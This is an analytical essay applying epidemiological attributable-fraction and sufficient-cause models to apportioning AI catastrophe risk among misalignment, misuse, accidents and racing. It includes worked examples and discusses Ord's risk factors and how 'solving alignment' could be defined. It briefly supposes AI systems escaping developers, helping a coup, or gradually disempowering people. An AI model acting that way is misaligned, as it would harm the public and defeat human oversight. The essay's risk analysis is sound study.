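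The example assumes that none of its four causes ever prevents a catastrophe, but a pie can contain the absence of a cause. For instance, if careful companies slowed down, a reckless one might take the lead, and the absence of racing would then be a slice. The example also assumes that a complete pie always leads to a catastrophe. VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, study outcomes that remain partly random for each individual even when the exposures are fixed. We can leave out this randomness because each of the 1,000 futures is a complete course of events, and chance only decides which future we get.

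### What the labels hide

Because there are 100 catastrophes, each one in the table adds one percentage point to a label's share. Misalignment gets 20 + 30 = 50%, misuse gets 10 + 10 = 20%, accident gets 10%, and racing gets 0%. The remaining 20% is ambiguous.

Yet racing is a component cause in 50 of the 100 catastrophes, and ending it would have prevented all 50. None of them is attributed to racing because each also involves a misaligned system, a malicious person or an accident, and the label goes to that more immediate cause. Google DeepMind's category of structural risks wouldn't help much, because it excludes catastrophes that changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would have prevented, and these 50 are all of that kind.

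An analyst could label all 50 as "racing". Misalignment would then fall from 50% to 20%, misuse from 20% to 10% and accident from 10% to zero, even though the 1,000 futures had not changed. A policymaker who saw only the new figures might think alignment research was much less useful than one who saw the old figures would, even though it could prevent the same catastrophes.

People can also disagree about how to classify the ambiguous futures. Counting every catastrophe involving a malicious person as misuse raises misuse to 40%, and counting every catastrophe involving a misaligned system as misalignment raises misalignment to 70%. Neither rule distinguishes the 10 futures that needed both causes from the 10 that needed only one.

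### Different pies, same risks

The model's main limit is that different sets of sufficient causes can produce exactly the same risks, so even perfect data on how often the outcome happens may not show which set is right.

Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, demonstrate this with a group of two people. The first person falls ill if exposed to either of two causes, and the second only if exposed to both. With no exposure nobody falls ill, with either one alone half the group does, and with both everybody does. But we would see the same pattern if one person were susceptible only to the first cause and the other only to the second, in which case the two causes would not work together in anyone.

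The 20 ambiguous futures in the example have the same structure. Suppose we replace them with 10 futures in which only misalignment matters and 10 in which only misuse matters. The number of catastrophes among the 20 would be the same under every combination of the two causes:

| Sufficient causes in the 20 futures | Neither present | Only M present | Only U present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
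| 10 need both, 10 need either | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 need M, 10 need U | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Nobody could tell these two versions apart by counting catastrophes, however many times they ran the world with and without each cause. But the label shares would change to 60% of catastrophes for misalignment and 30% for misuse, with no ambiguous futures left.

With two causes, the data can provide at most four risks: the risk with neither cause, with only the first, with only the second and with both. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, counts nine classes of causal pie (a set of conditions that together produce the outcome), because a pie can require each cause to be present, require it to be absent or not involve it. The four risks therefore aren't enough to determine how much each class contributes.

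Lee adds that if neither cause ever prevents the outcome, only four classes are left and the data can identify the model. This seems to require ruling out redundancy too. Pearce and Greenland's example has no preventive effects, but it still has two explanations because one person may have two separate routes to the disease.

Assumptions can narrow the possibilities. Lee reanalysed a study of high blood pressure in 4,897 people, in which 27% of those who were both overweight and aged 40 or over had the condition. Assuming that no two pies are completed at exactly the same moment, Lee calculated that a pie requiring both factors was complete in at least 15% of these cases, and possibly in all of them. The 15% figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some patterns of risk give stronger evidence that two causes act together, and there are tests for this.

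Even if we knew how every individual future would turn out under every combination of causes, we could not always identify the pies. According to *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2013), two models can give the same outcomes in every case but differ on whether two causes ever appear in the same pie.

For example, a misaligned system might have two dangerous flaws, one that no test would have found and one that longer testing would have found if the developer hadn't been racing. If either flaw alone is enough for a catastrophe, ending the race wouldn't prevent it. This case therefore looks exactly like one in which the system had only the undetectable flaw and racing played no part, even though misalignment and racing had together completed a sufficient cause.

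The epidemiologist Charles Poole has questioned whether researchers need causal pies to explain redundancy. In a commentary on Gatto and Campbell's work, he asked whether redundancy has to be explained "in terms any deeper than those of potential outcomes" (quoted in Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz, 2010, *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*). I don't think it does when we're calculating how many catastrophes we'd prevent by removing a cause.

 

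Both versions of the 20 ambiguous futures give the same count whichever causes we remove. The pies are still convenient for writing the example down. Four causes can be present or absent in 16 combinations, and listing each future's outcome under all 16 would be much harder to read or argue about than seven rows.

For AI, the rows have to come from judgement about how catastrophes would happen, because there are no past catastrophes to count. Two experts could agree on the risk under every combination of causes and still disagree about whether misalignment and misuse ever combine to cause a catastrophe.

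### Amplifying misalignment or producing it

The row "M with R" could describe two different processes. In the table, the system is misaligned whether or not companies race, and racing amplifies the danger because the developer has no time to find the problem. But racing could also cause the misalignment. A company in a hurry might use a faster training method that gives the system the wrong goals, when a slower one would have given it the right ones. Once that system exists, it is dangerous even if the race ends.

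Medicine has examples of both. Vineis and Kriebel describe Ottman's classification of the ways genes and environments interact. In phenylketonuria, the faulty genes produce the risk factor itself, a harmful build-up of phenylalanine. In xeroderma pigmentosum, a rare inherited disorder, the faulty genes make an external risk factor more harmful. The body can't properly repair DNA damage from ultraviolet light, so sunlight causes far more skin cancer than it does in other people.

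If racing amplifies misalignment, it is what Höfler calls an effect modifier, a factor that changes how much harm another cause does. If racing produces misalignment, misalignment is a mediator, a step on the way from racing to catastrophe. Gatto and Campbell draw cases where one cause produces another as two tiers of pies. Racing and some background conditions would complete the pie for misalignment, which would be a slice of the pie for catastrophe.

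Removing a cause doesn't show whether racing amplifies misalignment or produces it, because the result is the same either way. In the "M with R" row, ending the race prevents all 30 catastrophes, whether because developers find the misalignment in time (if racing amplifies it) or because the systems are never misaligned (if racing produces it). Solving misalignment also prevents all 30 in both cases.

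The difference appears if we remove racing but force misalignment to be present:

| Change to the 30 futures | Catastrophes if R amplifies M | Catastrophes if R produces M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Remove R | 0 | 0 |
| Remove M | 0 | 0 |
| Remove R, but force M to be present | 0 | 30 |

Forcing misalignment to be present is similar to what would happen if companies agreed to stop racing after they had already trained the misaligned systems. The agreement could still prevent all 30 catastrophes if racing only amplifies misalignment and developers still had time to do the missing tests. If racing produced the misalignment, the agreement would come too late to prevent any of them, and someone would have to fix or shut down the systems.

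Racing could also both cause misalignment and amplify its effects. Suzuki's version of the model allows a cause to produce an intermediate condition and then act jointly with it. For example, a rushed company might train a misaligned system and then skip the tests that would have caught it. A late agreement would still help in that case, just as it would under pure amplification, so the last row of the table can't distinguish the two. We would also need to know whether the system would have been misaligned without the race.

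The results also differ when we add racing to futures where nobody would otherwise have raced. If racing only amplifies misalignment, starting a race does no harm through this route when every system is aligned, but if racing produces misalignment, it could turn some of those safe futures into catastrophes. The table can't show how many, because it lists only the 100 futures that already end in catastrophe.

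## Calculating what removing each cause would prevent

The table of 1,000 futures lists what each catastrophe needed, so we can work out what removing a cause would prevent by crossing out the rows that depend on it. To turn the result into an attributable fraction, we compare the fall in risk with the risk we started from:

attributable fraction = (risk now − risk with the cause removed) / risk now

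If misalignment (M) disappeared and nothing else changed directly, the 20 catastrophes that need only misalignment would not happen, nor would the 30 that also need racing or the 10 that also need misuse. The 10 futures with redundant causes would still end in catastrophe, because the terrorists would release their pathogen anyway. Removing misalignment therefore prevents 60 of the 100 catastrophes. The risk falls from 10% to 4%, and the attributable fraction is (10 − 4) / 10 = 60%.

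The same calculation for misuse (U), accident (A) and racing (R) gives:

| Cause removed | Catastrophes prevented | Risk afterwards | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 | 4% | 60% |
| U | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 7% | 30% |
| A | 10 | 9% | 10% |
| R | 30 + 10 + 10 = 50 | 5% | 50% |
| Sum | 150 | | 150% |

Racing and misuse both look more important than they did under the labels, which gave them 0% and 20%.

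*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) describes two ways people read attributable fractions. Some take the fraction as the share of the outcome that a cause explains, and others as the share that would disappear without the cause. The calculation above supports only the second reading. Misalignment's 60% excludes the 10 redundant futures, even though a misaligned system may well be what kills people in them.

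### Why the fractions add up to 150%

A catastrophe adds to the sum once for every cause whose removal would have prevented it:

| Catastrophes | Ways to prevent each by removing one cause | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 30 that need one listed cause | 1 | 30 |
| 60 that need two listed causes | 2 | 120 |
| 10 with redundant causes | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 50 points above 100% because we count 60 catastrophes a second time and leave 10 out altogether.

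Rowe, Powell and Flanders explained such totals in their 2004 paper *Why population-attributable fractions can sum to more than one*. Someone with several risk factors can often avoid a disease in several ways, so the same prevented case can count toward each factor's fraction. As with phenylketonuria, each fraction is correct by itself.

Our World in Data's *Why isn't it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives the example of five imaginary people who died after different amounts of exposure to hepatitis C, smoking and alcohol. Removing hepatitis C alone would have saved three of the five, or 60%. Removing smoking alone would also have saved three. Removing both would have saved four, or 80%. At least two people must therefore be in both groups of three, and adding the two 60% figures would count them twice.

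In the running example, misalignment's 60% and racing's 50% both include the 30 futures in which a hurried developer launched a misaligned system. Aligning the systems already prevents those 30 catastrophes, so we can't count them again when we also end the race. Removing both causes therefore prevents 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 catastrophes and leaves 20. Each percentage describes the effect of removing one cause alone from the same original 100 catastrophes, so removing more causes can never prevent more than 100.

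Adding two fractions can also give the right answer by coincidence. Misalignment's 60% and misuse's 30% add up to 90%, and removing both does prevent 90 catastrophes. The sum double-counts the 10 futures in which catastrophe needs both causes, but it also leaves out the 10 in which either cause would have been enough, so the errors cancel.

Subtracting fractions from 100% is no safer, as the dispute over cancer and work showed. Our World in Data points out that if two risk factors have fractions of 50% and 30%, other causes don't necessarily explain the remaining 20%. If neither factor ever prevents the disease, removing both could prevent as little as 50% of cases, if the 30% all lie within the 50%, or as much as 100%, if the two groups don't overlap and all the remaining cases would be prevented only by removing both factors.

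Levine gives another example of the same mistake. The major known risk factors for breast cancer had an attributable fraction of about 25%, which some people took to mean that the other 75% of the disease was not understood. But unknown causes could also be necessary for all of the 25%.

### Levin's formula

Epidemiologists don't have a table that lists what each case needed. They usually know how many people a cause affects and how much more often those people fall ill. In 1953, in a paper on lung cancer, Morton Levin published a formula that turns these two numbers into an attributable fraction:

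attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the proportion of the population exposed to the cause, and RR is the relative risk (or risk ratio), the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If exposure triples the risk, RR is 3.

Levin's formula follows from the definition. Call the risk among unexposed people r. Exposed people have a risk of r × RR, which is r(RR − 1) higher. They make up a proportion p of the population, so the average risk is r + r × p(RR − 1). If removing the exposure would bring everyone's risk down to r, the average risk would fall by r × p(RR − 1). Dividing this fall by the original average risk cancels r and gives Levin's formula.

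Suppose AI systems are misaligned in 500 of the 1,000 futures. Of the 100 catastrophes, 80 happen in the misaligned half and 20 in the aligned half. The risks are 16% and 4%, so RR is 4. Levin's formula gives 0.5 × 3 / (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 1.5 / 2.5 = 60%, which is correct.

The calculation is correct because the aligned half shows what would have happened in the misaligned half without misalignment. Removing misalignment prevents 60 of the 80 catastrophes in the misaligned half and leaves 20, the same number as in the aligned half. A comparison like this is confounded when the two groups would have had different risks even without the exposure, which here is misalignment.

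For example, careless developers might be more likely both to build misaligned systems and to leave their systems open to misuse and accidents. Suppose that 90 catastrophes now happen in the misaligned half and 10 in the aligned half, and that removing misalignment would still prevent 60. The misaligned half would then have 30 left, three times as many as the aligned half, because of carelessness. The observed risks are 18% and 2%, so RR is 9 and Levin's formula gives 0.5 × 8 / (1 + 0.5 × 8) = 80%, but the true fraction is still 60%.

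Levin's formula underestimates the share of catastrophes that removing misalignment would prevent, even with the correct relative risk. Misalignment raises the number of catastrophes in the misaligned half from 30 to 90, so its true relative risk is 3. The formula then gives 0.5 × 2 / (1 + 0.5 × 2) = 50%, which is too low because it assumes that both halves have the same background risk and so applies the tripling to a baseline that is too small.

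A formula associated with Olli Miettinen, who published on the subject in 1974, avoids this problem:

attributable fraction = p_d(RR − 1) / RR

The proportion p_d is the share of cases that were exposed, not the share of the whole population that was exposed. In the example, 90 of the 100 catastrophes happen in misaligned futures, so p_d is 0.9. With the corrected relative risk of 3, the fraction is 0.9 × 2 / 3 = 60%.

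The mistake is common because cancer studies nearly always correct for at least age and sex. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, criticise estimates of work-related cancer that put corrected relative risks into Levin's formula. They cite one worked example in which this made the attributable fraction about 15% too low, and a later analysis in which the bias was around 20%. Other researchers have found errors in the opposite direction.

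Miettinen's formula has little practical use for AI, since nobody can count how many past AI catastrophes involved misalignment. But it offers a lesson for people who estimate the risk with and without a cause by imagining two kinds of world. An expert who imagines a world with aligned AI may also picture careful companies and competent governments. The difference in risk between that world and ours would then include the benefits of care and competence, as in the 80% figure above.

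### How the definition of a cause changes its fraction

Even without confounding, defining a cause more broadly tends to increase its attributable fraction. Levine gives the extreme example of defining "being over 15" as a risk factor for breast cancer. The attributable fraction would be essentially 100%, but nobody would learn anything about what causes the disease. Broadening a definition raises the fraction whenever the newly included people have a higher risk than those who remain unexposed.

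In the running example, suppose an analyst defines misalignment as any harmful behaviour that the developer didn't intend. The early-warning system that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack would then count as misaligned. Removing "misalignment" would prevent 70 catastrophes instead of 60, and the fraction would rise to 70%, although the 1,000 futures would be the same. Alignment research would be no more useful than before unless it also prevented such mistakes.

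Broad categories can also distort estimates when researchers apply results from one place to another, because two populations can have the same proportion of exposed people but very different amounts of heavy exposure. Erren and Morfeld describe an example with real data from Sweden and the United States, in which dividing people into only "exposed" and "unexposed" gave a fraction of 25%, while using three levels of exposure gave 15%. In AI, "companies are racing" could describe a rush to release a chatbot a week early or a decision to skip safety testing altogether, and a fraction estimated for one would be a poor guide to the other.

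Even a correctly calculated fraction may not predict how much harm removing a cause would prevent. Levine lists three standard conditions for treating the fraction as the preventable share: the estimate must be unbiased, the exposure must cause the outcome, and removing the exposure must leave the other risk factors unchanged. She adds that someone must be able to name an intervention that would remove the exposure in this way. So far, "if misalignment disappeared" describes only a change to the calculation, and different ways of making systems safer could have different effects.

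### Independent risks add up to less than 100%

When every catastrophe has one or more causes that could have produced it by themselves, the fractions err the other way. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and a 10% chance of one from misuse. Either would be enough, and the two are independent, so neither makes the other more or less likely. In 100 futures, we would expect:

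| What would happen | Risks of 20% and 10% | Risks of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the misalignment catastrophe | 18 | 81 |
| Only the misuse catastrophe | 8 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 9 |
| Neither | 72 | 9 |
| **Total risk** | **28%** | **91%** |

With risks of 20% and 10%, removing misalignment reduces the total risk from 28% to 10%, a fall of 18 percentage points. Removing misuse reduces it from 28% to 20%, a fall of 8 points. The attributable fractions are 18 / 28 = 64.3% and 8 / 28 = 28.6%, which add up to about 93%. The remaining 7% comes from the 2 in 100 futures in which misalignment and misuse would each have caused a catastrophe. Removing only one cause doesn't prevent catastrophe in these futures, so they aren't included in either fraction.

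The effect is much stronger when one of the risks is very high. If the risk from misalignment is 90% and the risk from misuse is 10%, removing misalignment prevents 81 percentage points of risk, but removing misuse prevents only 1. Misalignment is nine times as likely as misuse, but removing it prevents 81 times as much risk. Someone who is almost certain that misaligned AI will destroy humanity should therefore see very little benefit in preventing misuse alone. If alignment were solved first, preventing misuse would remove 10 points.

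Ratios of probabilities can therefore be misleading. *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post about Ord's book, compares a hypothetical 1 in 6 risk of extinction from rogue AI with a 1 in 100,000 risk from an asteroid. It concludes from their ratio that eliminating the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable. If the risks are independent, the figure is about 20,000, because there is a 1 in 6 chance that rogue AI would kill everyone the asteroid defence had saved. This correction hardly changes the conclusion, because the ratio is already so large.

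Ord discusses this effect in Appendix D of *The Precipice* and, as the philosopher Adam Elga points out in a forum comment, notes that it makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. Elga considers two independent risks, one of 20% and one of 1%. Cutting the larger by one percentage point lowers total risk by 0.99 points, while cutting the smaller by one point lowers it by 0.8, so the first cut is about 24% more effective. If the larger risk is 10%, the advantage falls to 10%, which Elga calls modest.

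The shortfall from 100% therefore matters more when the estimated risks are higher. Two independent risks of 5% give a total risk of 9.75%, and their attributable fractions add up to about 97%, so an analyst could ignore the gap for most purposes. With two independent 50% risks, the total is 75%. Removing either would prevent 25 percentage points, a third of the total, so the fractions add up to about 67%.

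In futures where both catastrophes were coming, removing the first may only postpone disaster. Erren and Morfeld discuss the same problem with deaths. Everyone dies once, so removing a cause of death delays deaths but doesn't reduce their number. Erren and Morfeld imagine a drug with no side effects that prevents heart disease. People who take it live longer, and more of them eventually die of cancer, so a simple count of cancer deaths would make the drug look harmful.

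An AI catastrophe, unlike death, might never happen. But AI risk is usually estimated up to a particular date, and any catastrophe delayed past that date is counted as prevented in the attributable fraction. If stopping a misuse catastrophe in 2040 leaves a misaligned system to cause another in 2110, the total risk by 2100 falls but the total risk by 2120 doesn't. Preventing misuse could also increase the number of catastrophes labelled "misalignment", because more futures would last long enough for misalignment to cause one.

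The gap also depends on whether the risks are independent. Suppose the risks are still 20% and 10%, but a misuse catastrophe is on the way only when a misalignment catastrophe is too, perhaps because both depend on the same reckless company. Total risk is then 20%. Removing misalignment prevents 10 points and removing misuse prevents none, so the fractions add up to only 50%. If the two catastrophes can never both be on the way, total risk is 30%, removing misalignment prevents 20 points, removing misuse prevents 10, and the fractions add up to 100%.

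### The shift-work example

Erren and Morfeld seem to contradict that last result. Responding to a study that attributed about half of British women's work-related cancers to shift work, they wanted to show that attributable fractions can't be added together even when nobody has more than one exposure. In their invented example, 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk of cancer, another 30% have an exposure that triples it, and nobody has both.

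Levin's formula gives 0.2 / 1.2 = 16.7% for the first exposure and 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5% for the second, which add up to 54.2%. Erren and Morfeld calculate the figure for both together as 0.8 / 1.8, which they give as 44.5%. But if no case can involve both exposures, adding the two separate figures should not count any case twice.

Counting people makes the mistake easier to find. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and those with neither exposure have a 10% risk of cancer:

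| Group | People | Risk | Cases | Cases due to the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 500 | 10% | 50 | 0 |
| First exposure | 200 | 20% | 40 | 20 |
| Second exposure | 300 | 30% | 90 | 60 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 18% | 180 | 80 |

Removing the first exposure would prevent 20 of the 180 cases, or 11.1%. Removing the second would prevent 60, or 33.3%. These add up to 44.4%, which is also the share that removing both would prevent.

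Levin's formula gives 16.7% for the first exposure because it divides the same 20 cases by 120, the total if the second exposure didn't exist. For the second exposure, it divides 60 by 160, which leaves out the 20 extra cases from the first. Both fractions are too large because their denominators are too small.

The underlying problem is confounding, even though the example assumes there is none. Levin's formula treats everyone without the first exposure as having the baseline risk of 10%. But 300 of those 800 people have the second exposure, which triples their risk, while nobody with the first exposure has it. Miettinen's formula gives the right answers. People with the first exposure account for 40 of the 180 cases, and half of those 40 are due to the exposure, so it causes 20 of the 180 cases, or 11.1%. The same calculation gives 33.3% for the second exposure.

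Erren and Morfeld also try a common method for combining fractions, which multiplies the shares left after each removal and subtracts the product from 1: 1 − (1 − 0.167)(1 − 0.375) = 47.9%. This is closer to 44.4% but still wrong, because the method works when exposures are independent and their relative risks multiply, and these exposures are mutually exclusive. The example is a good warning about formulas, but not evidence that correctly calculated fractions fail to add up when exposures never occur together.

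An analyst of AI risk could make the same mistake with survey results. Suppose one expert estimates misalignment's share of the risk in a world without misuse, and another estimates misuse's share in a world without misalignment. Each expert's total leaves out some catastrophes, so adding the two percentages would overstate how much solving both problems could prevent, even if no catastrophe involved both.

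### Ord's risk factors

In *The Precipice*, Ord applies the idea behind the attributable fraction to existential risk, but states the result in percentage points. He calls a condition that amplifies risk a "risk factor", to distinguish it from a risk such as an asteroid, which could destroy humanity's potential directly.

Ord explained the measure in a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He measures a risk factor's contribution by how much total existential risk over the coming century would fall if that factor were eliminated. For example, he guesses that ruling out war between great powers, including cold wars, would remove about a tenth of the total, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

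Ord puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is 1 in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. (In the interview, he rounds this to "something like a percentage point".) Ord's measure is the current risk minus the risk with the factor removed. Dividing that difference by the total risk gives the attributable fraction, which is 10% here. In the running example, racing contributes 5 percentage points of a 10% total risk, so its attributable fraction is 50%.

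Ord measures risk factors in percentage points, so he can compare them directly with ordinary risks. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes the book's rule that the importance of an existential risk is usually "the amount it contributes to total [existential] risk". By this measure, great-power war matters far more than asteroids, which Ord puts at far below 1% per century. He thinks people who worry about existential risk may overlook this. They may admire someone who works on asteroids but see someone who works on relations between the United States and China as outside their field.

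Ord says that the contributions of risk factors "don't have to add to one", because they can overlap. Once one factor has been removed, removing another may not prevent as much risk as it would have alone. In the running example, ending the race prevents 5 percentage points of risk if misalignment is still a problem. If alignment has already been solved, ending the race prevents only 2 points, which come from the 10 misuse catastrophes and 10 accidents that also needed a race.

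For the same reason, a risk factor can contribute a lot only if it acts on a large risk. Ord guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, and suggests that it might do so by straining governments and international institutions. If this strain raised the risk from AI by a tenth, from about 9.1% to 10%, removing the strain would lower that risk by about 0.9 percentage points. He is more doubtful about scenarios in which climate change makes a natural pandemic deadlier, and puts the chance of extinction from such a pandemic at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and it made extinction from a pandemic ten times as likely, climate change would add only about 0.0045 percentage points by this route, roughly 200 times less than in the AI example.

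## Specifying what "if alignment were solved" means

We can cross out a row of the table without asking how anyone would eliminate misalignment. In practice, somebody would have to train AI systems in a new way, pass a law or stop building some systems, and each change could leave a different number of catastrophes. As a forecast, the 60% for misalignment is incomplete until we know which change it refers to. Epidemiologists have long argued about the same problem, mostly using the example of obesity.

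### Obesity and contaminated water

In 2008, Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman questioned whether studies that compare the death rates of heavier and lighter people can measure an effect of obesity. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, quotes their two reasons before disputing them: the studies don't say which ways of changing body mass index they are comparing, and different ways could affect lifespan differently even if they lead to the same body mass index.

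For example, a person could lose 15 kilograms through moderate exercise or by taking up smoking. We would expect these to affect lifespan differently, so "the effect of losing 15 kilograms" isn't a single number. According to Hernán's page at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" isn't a good scientific question, although people often take it for granted.

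Hernán returned to the subject in 2016 with an article called *Does Water Kill?*, which uses the London cholera epidemic of 1854. The physician John Snow worked out that people were dying because of their water. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, a set of slides for a reading group at Princeton, shows how to make the question in Hernán's title more specific one step at a time:

- Does drinking water kill?
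- Does drinking a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump kill?
- Does it kill between 31 August and 10 September?
- Does it kill compared with drinking all your water from other pumps?
- Does it kill if you don't start a rehydration treatment when diarrhoea begins?

Hernán advises adding details to a question "until no meaningful vagueness remains". Each added detail rules out a reading of the question that could have a different answer. Specifying the comparison with other pumps matters because someone who avoided Broad Street by drinking nothing would also die. Specifying the rehydration treatment matters because it might save a person who has already swallowed the water. "If alignment were solved" is about as specific as the first question on the list.

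### The consistency condition

The formal version of Hernán's complaint is that obesity studies violate a condition called consistency. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write A for the treatment a person actually received, Y for what actually happened to them, and Y(a) for what would have happened if somebody had set the treatment to a. Consistency then requires:

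if A = a, then Y = Y(a)

Setting a treatment to the value it already had should change nothing. If a future has aligned AI systems and ends well, it should also end well in the hypothetical case where we make its systems aligned. This could fail because "aligned" can cover several things, and the future might end well with the kind of alignment it had but badly with the kind we would have given it.

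VanderWeele and Hernan's main example is surgery. Suppose a hospital has three surgeons, and a patient would survive an operation by the first or second but not by the third. There is then no single answer to "what would happen if this patient had surgery?" To deal with this, they add a second term, k, for the version of the treatment. The question has one answer if, for every patient and every pair of versions k and k′:

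Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

Under treatment variation irrelevance, surgeons can differ in any way, provided that each patient would fare the same with all of them. A difference can be irrelevant to one outcome but important for another. Two kinds of aligned system might be equally unlikely to escape from their developers, for example, but one might be much more willing to help a dictator.

The effect of a treatment can also depend on whether people choose it or have it imposed on them. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of mothers who start breastfeeding, who differ in how long they continue and whether they add formula. Mothers persuaded to start by a programme might breastfeed for a different length of time from those who chose it themselves, and their babies might have different weights at three months. Similarly, an AI company that adopts an alignment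 method because its staff are worried about catastrophe may apply it more carefully than one that is only complying with a law.

Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption*, use causal pies to show the same problem. They imagine a trial in which people cycle 30 miles a week to lose weight. Unknown to the researchers, part of the path is hilly and part is flat. Some people would lose weight only on the hills, where they have to work hard, and others only on the flat, where they ride faster. If most rides in the trial were on hills, a later public programme on flat paths wouldn't reproduce the trial's result.

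A person's outcome can also depend on which treatment other people receive. In the same example, someone in the group that doesn't cycle notices that the cyclists look happier, takes up running and loses weight. AI companies also watch each other. If one company aligned its systems, its competitors might copy the method, or they might cut their own testing to catch up, and these responses would affect total risk differently.

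Schwartz and colleagues think a trial's result can be true despite hidden versions, because the hilly rides did cause the weight loss. They argue that the condition is needed to predict what will happen elsewhere, including what an actual programme would do, but not to identify what caused the outcome in the study's circumstances. Someone investigating an AI catastrophe could therefore conclude that misalignment caused it without describing a remedy, but would need to describe one to say how many future catastrophes that remedy would prevent.

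### Can a cause have an effect without a specified intervention?

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causation, thinks Hernán and Taubman confused a state with the means of producing it. Pearl writes do(obesity = x) for an imaginary change that sets a person's obesity to x and alters nothing else except what the obesity itself affects. The effect of that change is well defined even if no diet or exercise plan could produce it without other effects.

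Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, temperature or amount of gas, yet we still talk about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Pearl adds that Hernán and Taubman's standard would also rule out any effect of blood pressure, since the outcome can depend on how a doctor lowers it.

He also argues that such effects are useful in practice. No law or school programme can stop everybody from smoking, but a government can restrict cigarette advertising. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it reflects human biology and so applies in other countries, whereas the effect of advertising depends on how people in each place respond to it. If smoking had no effect on cancer, we would know that higher cigarette taxes couldn't reduce cancer by making people smoke less.

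The 60 catastrophes prevented in the running example are an effect in Pearl's sense. We calculate them by removing misalignment and leaving racing and misuse unchanged, without specifying how misalignment is removed. The result also has the use Pearl describes. If removing misalignment prevented no catastrophes, we could reject every proposal for reducing misalignment unless it had some other benefit.

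But the smoking example works well because lungs respond to smoke in much the same way whatever made the person light the cigarette. It is much less clear whether AI systems can be "not misaligned" in only one way that matters. Pearl says that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", gives a range of results unless we add further assumptions. Making AI systems "not misaligned" looks like this sort of action, because it doesn't specify what the systems should do instead.

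VanderWeele (2018), in *eAppendix for “On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework”*, takes a position between the two. VanderWeele treats a hypothetical intervention as just a description of a state that may be contrary to fact. The intervention is well defined if that state, together with the rest of the universe and the laws of nature, fixes a single outcome or a single set of probabilities for each person. Nobody has to be able to carry it out. We can sensibly ask what would happen if a person had a different version of one gene, even if no doctor can alter the gene, because we can easily imagine everything else staying the same.

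VanderWeele contrasts this with asking what would happen if a town's temperature were 40 degrees instead of 30. The wind, the air pressure and the temperature of neighbouring towns might also have to be different, and could differ in many ways. Naming a human action often reduces the ambiguity but doesn't always remove it. "Take this pill" is ambiguous for somebody who would recover only by taking it in the morning.

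Alignment seems hard to change without changing other things too. Today's developers would need different training methods to build only aligned systems, and perhaps more time, better tests or less pressure from competitors. An analyst who assumes alignment is solved has to decide which of these changes to assume as well.

Other critics reject the demand for well-defined interventions more broadly. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) worry that it limits the questions epidemiologists may ask and the evidence they may use. VanderWeele and others replied that interventions must be well defined but need not be humanly possible. In *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) answered that nobody had explained what an intervention is or what makes one well defined. VanderWeele's 2018 definition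 is partly an attempt to provide that explanation.

Someone dividing up AI risk doesn't have to settle which quantity to call "the effect of misalignment". Pearl accepts that real interventions have side effects, and his notation can describe them. His approach, which removes misalignment and changes nothing else, is a good place to start when asking whether misalignment matters at all. But anyone deciding what to fund or require will want the details Hernán asks for about the intervention, because its side effects may be as large as the effect of removing misalignment.

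### What solving alignment could include

Published definitions of alignment differ, so "if alignment were solved" can describe different changes. Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment covers only harm that the developer didn't intend, so a system that helped its own developer overthrow a government would not be misaligned. This would not count as misuse either, because no user would be acting against the developer's intent. In *AI Survival Stories*, by contrast, a system that routinely ignored its developer's instructions could count as aligned if its goals kept it from destroying humanity.

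These definitions leave open whether an aligned system obeys its operators or acts on good values of its own. The difference matters most when the operators want power. People planning a coup usually need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If obedient AI systems could do the same work, a small group might no longer need anyone else's cooperation. Systems with good values would presumably refuse to help, but somebody would have to choose those values and could choose the wrong ones.

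Sienicki and Sienicki describe gradual disempowerment, a slow and irreversible handover of decisions to AI systems. Neither kind of alignment would necessarily prevent it. Each system might do exactly what its owner asked, and each decision to rely on it might be sensible. Solving alignment could even speed up the handover, since people have more reason to hand decisions to a system they can trust. None of the seven rows in the running example covers this danger, so an analyst who counts permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe would need to add a row for it.

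Who has the method also matters. Suppose four companies could each build a dangerous system and would each be responsible for 15 of the 60 catastrophes that misalignment makes possible. If only one company solved alignment, it would prevent 15, unless its competitors copied the method or its systems could protect everyone else from the competitors' systems. The other three might adopt a cheap method voluntarily, but they would have more reason to avoid one that doubled their costs or delayed every release by six months.

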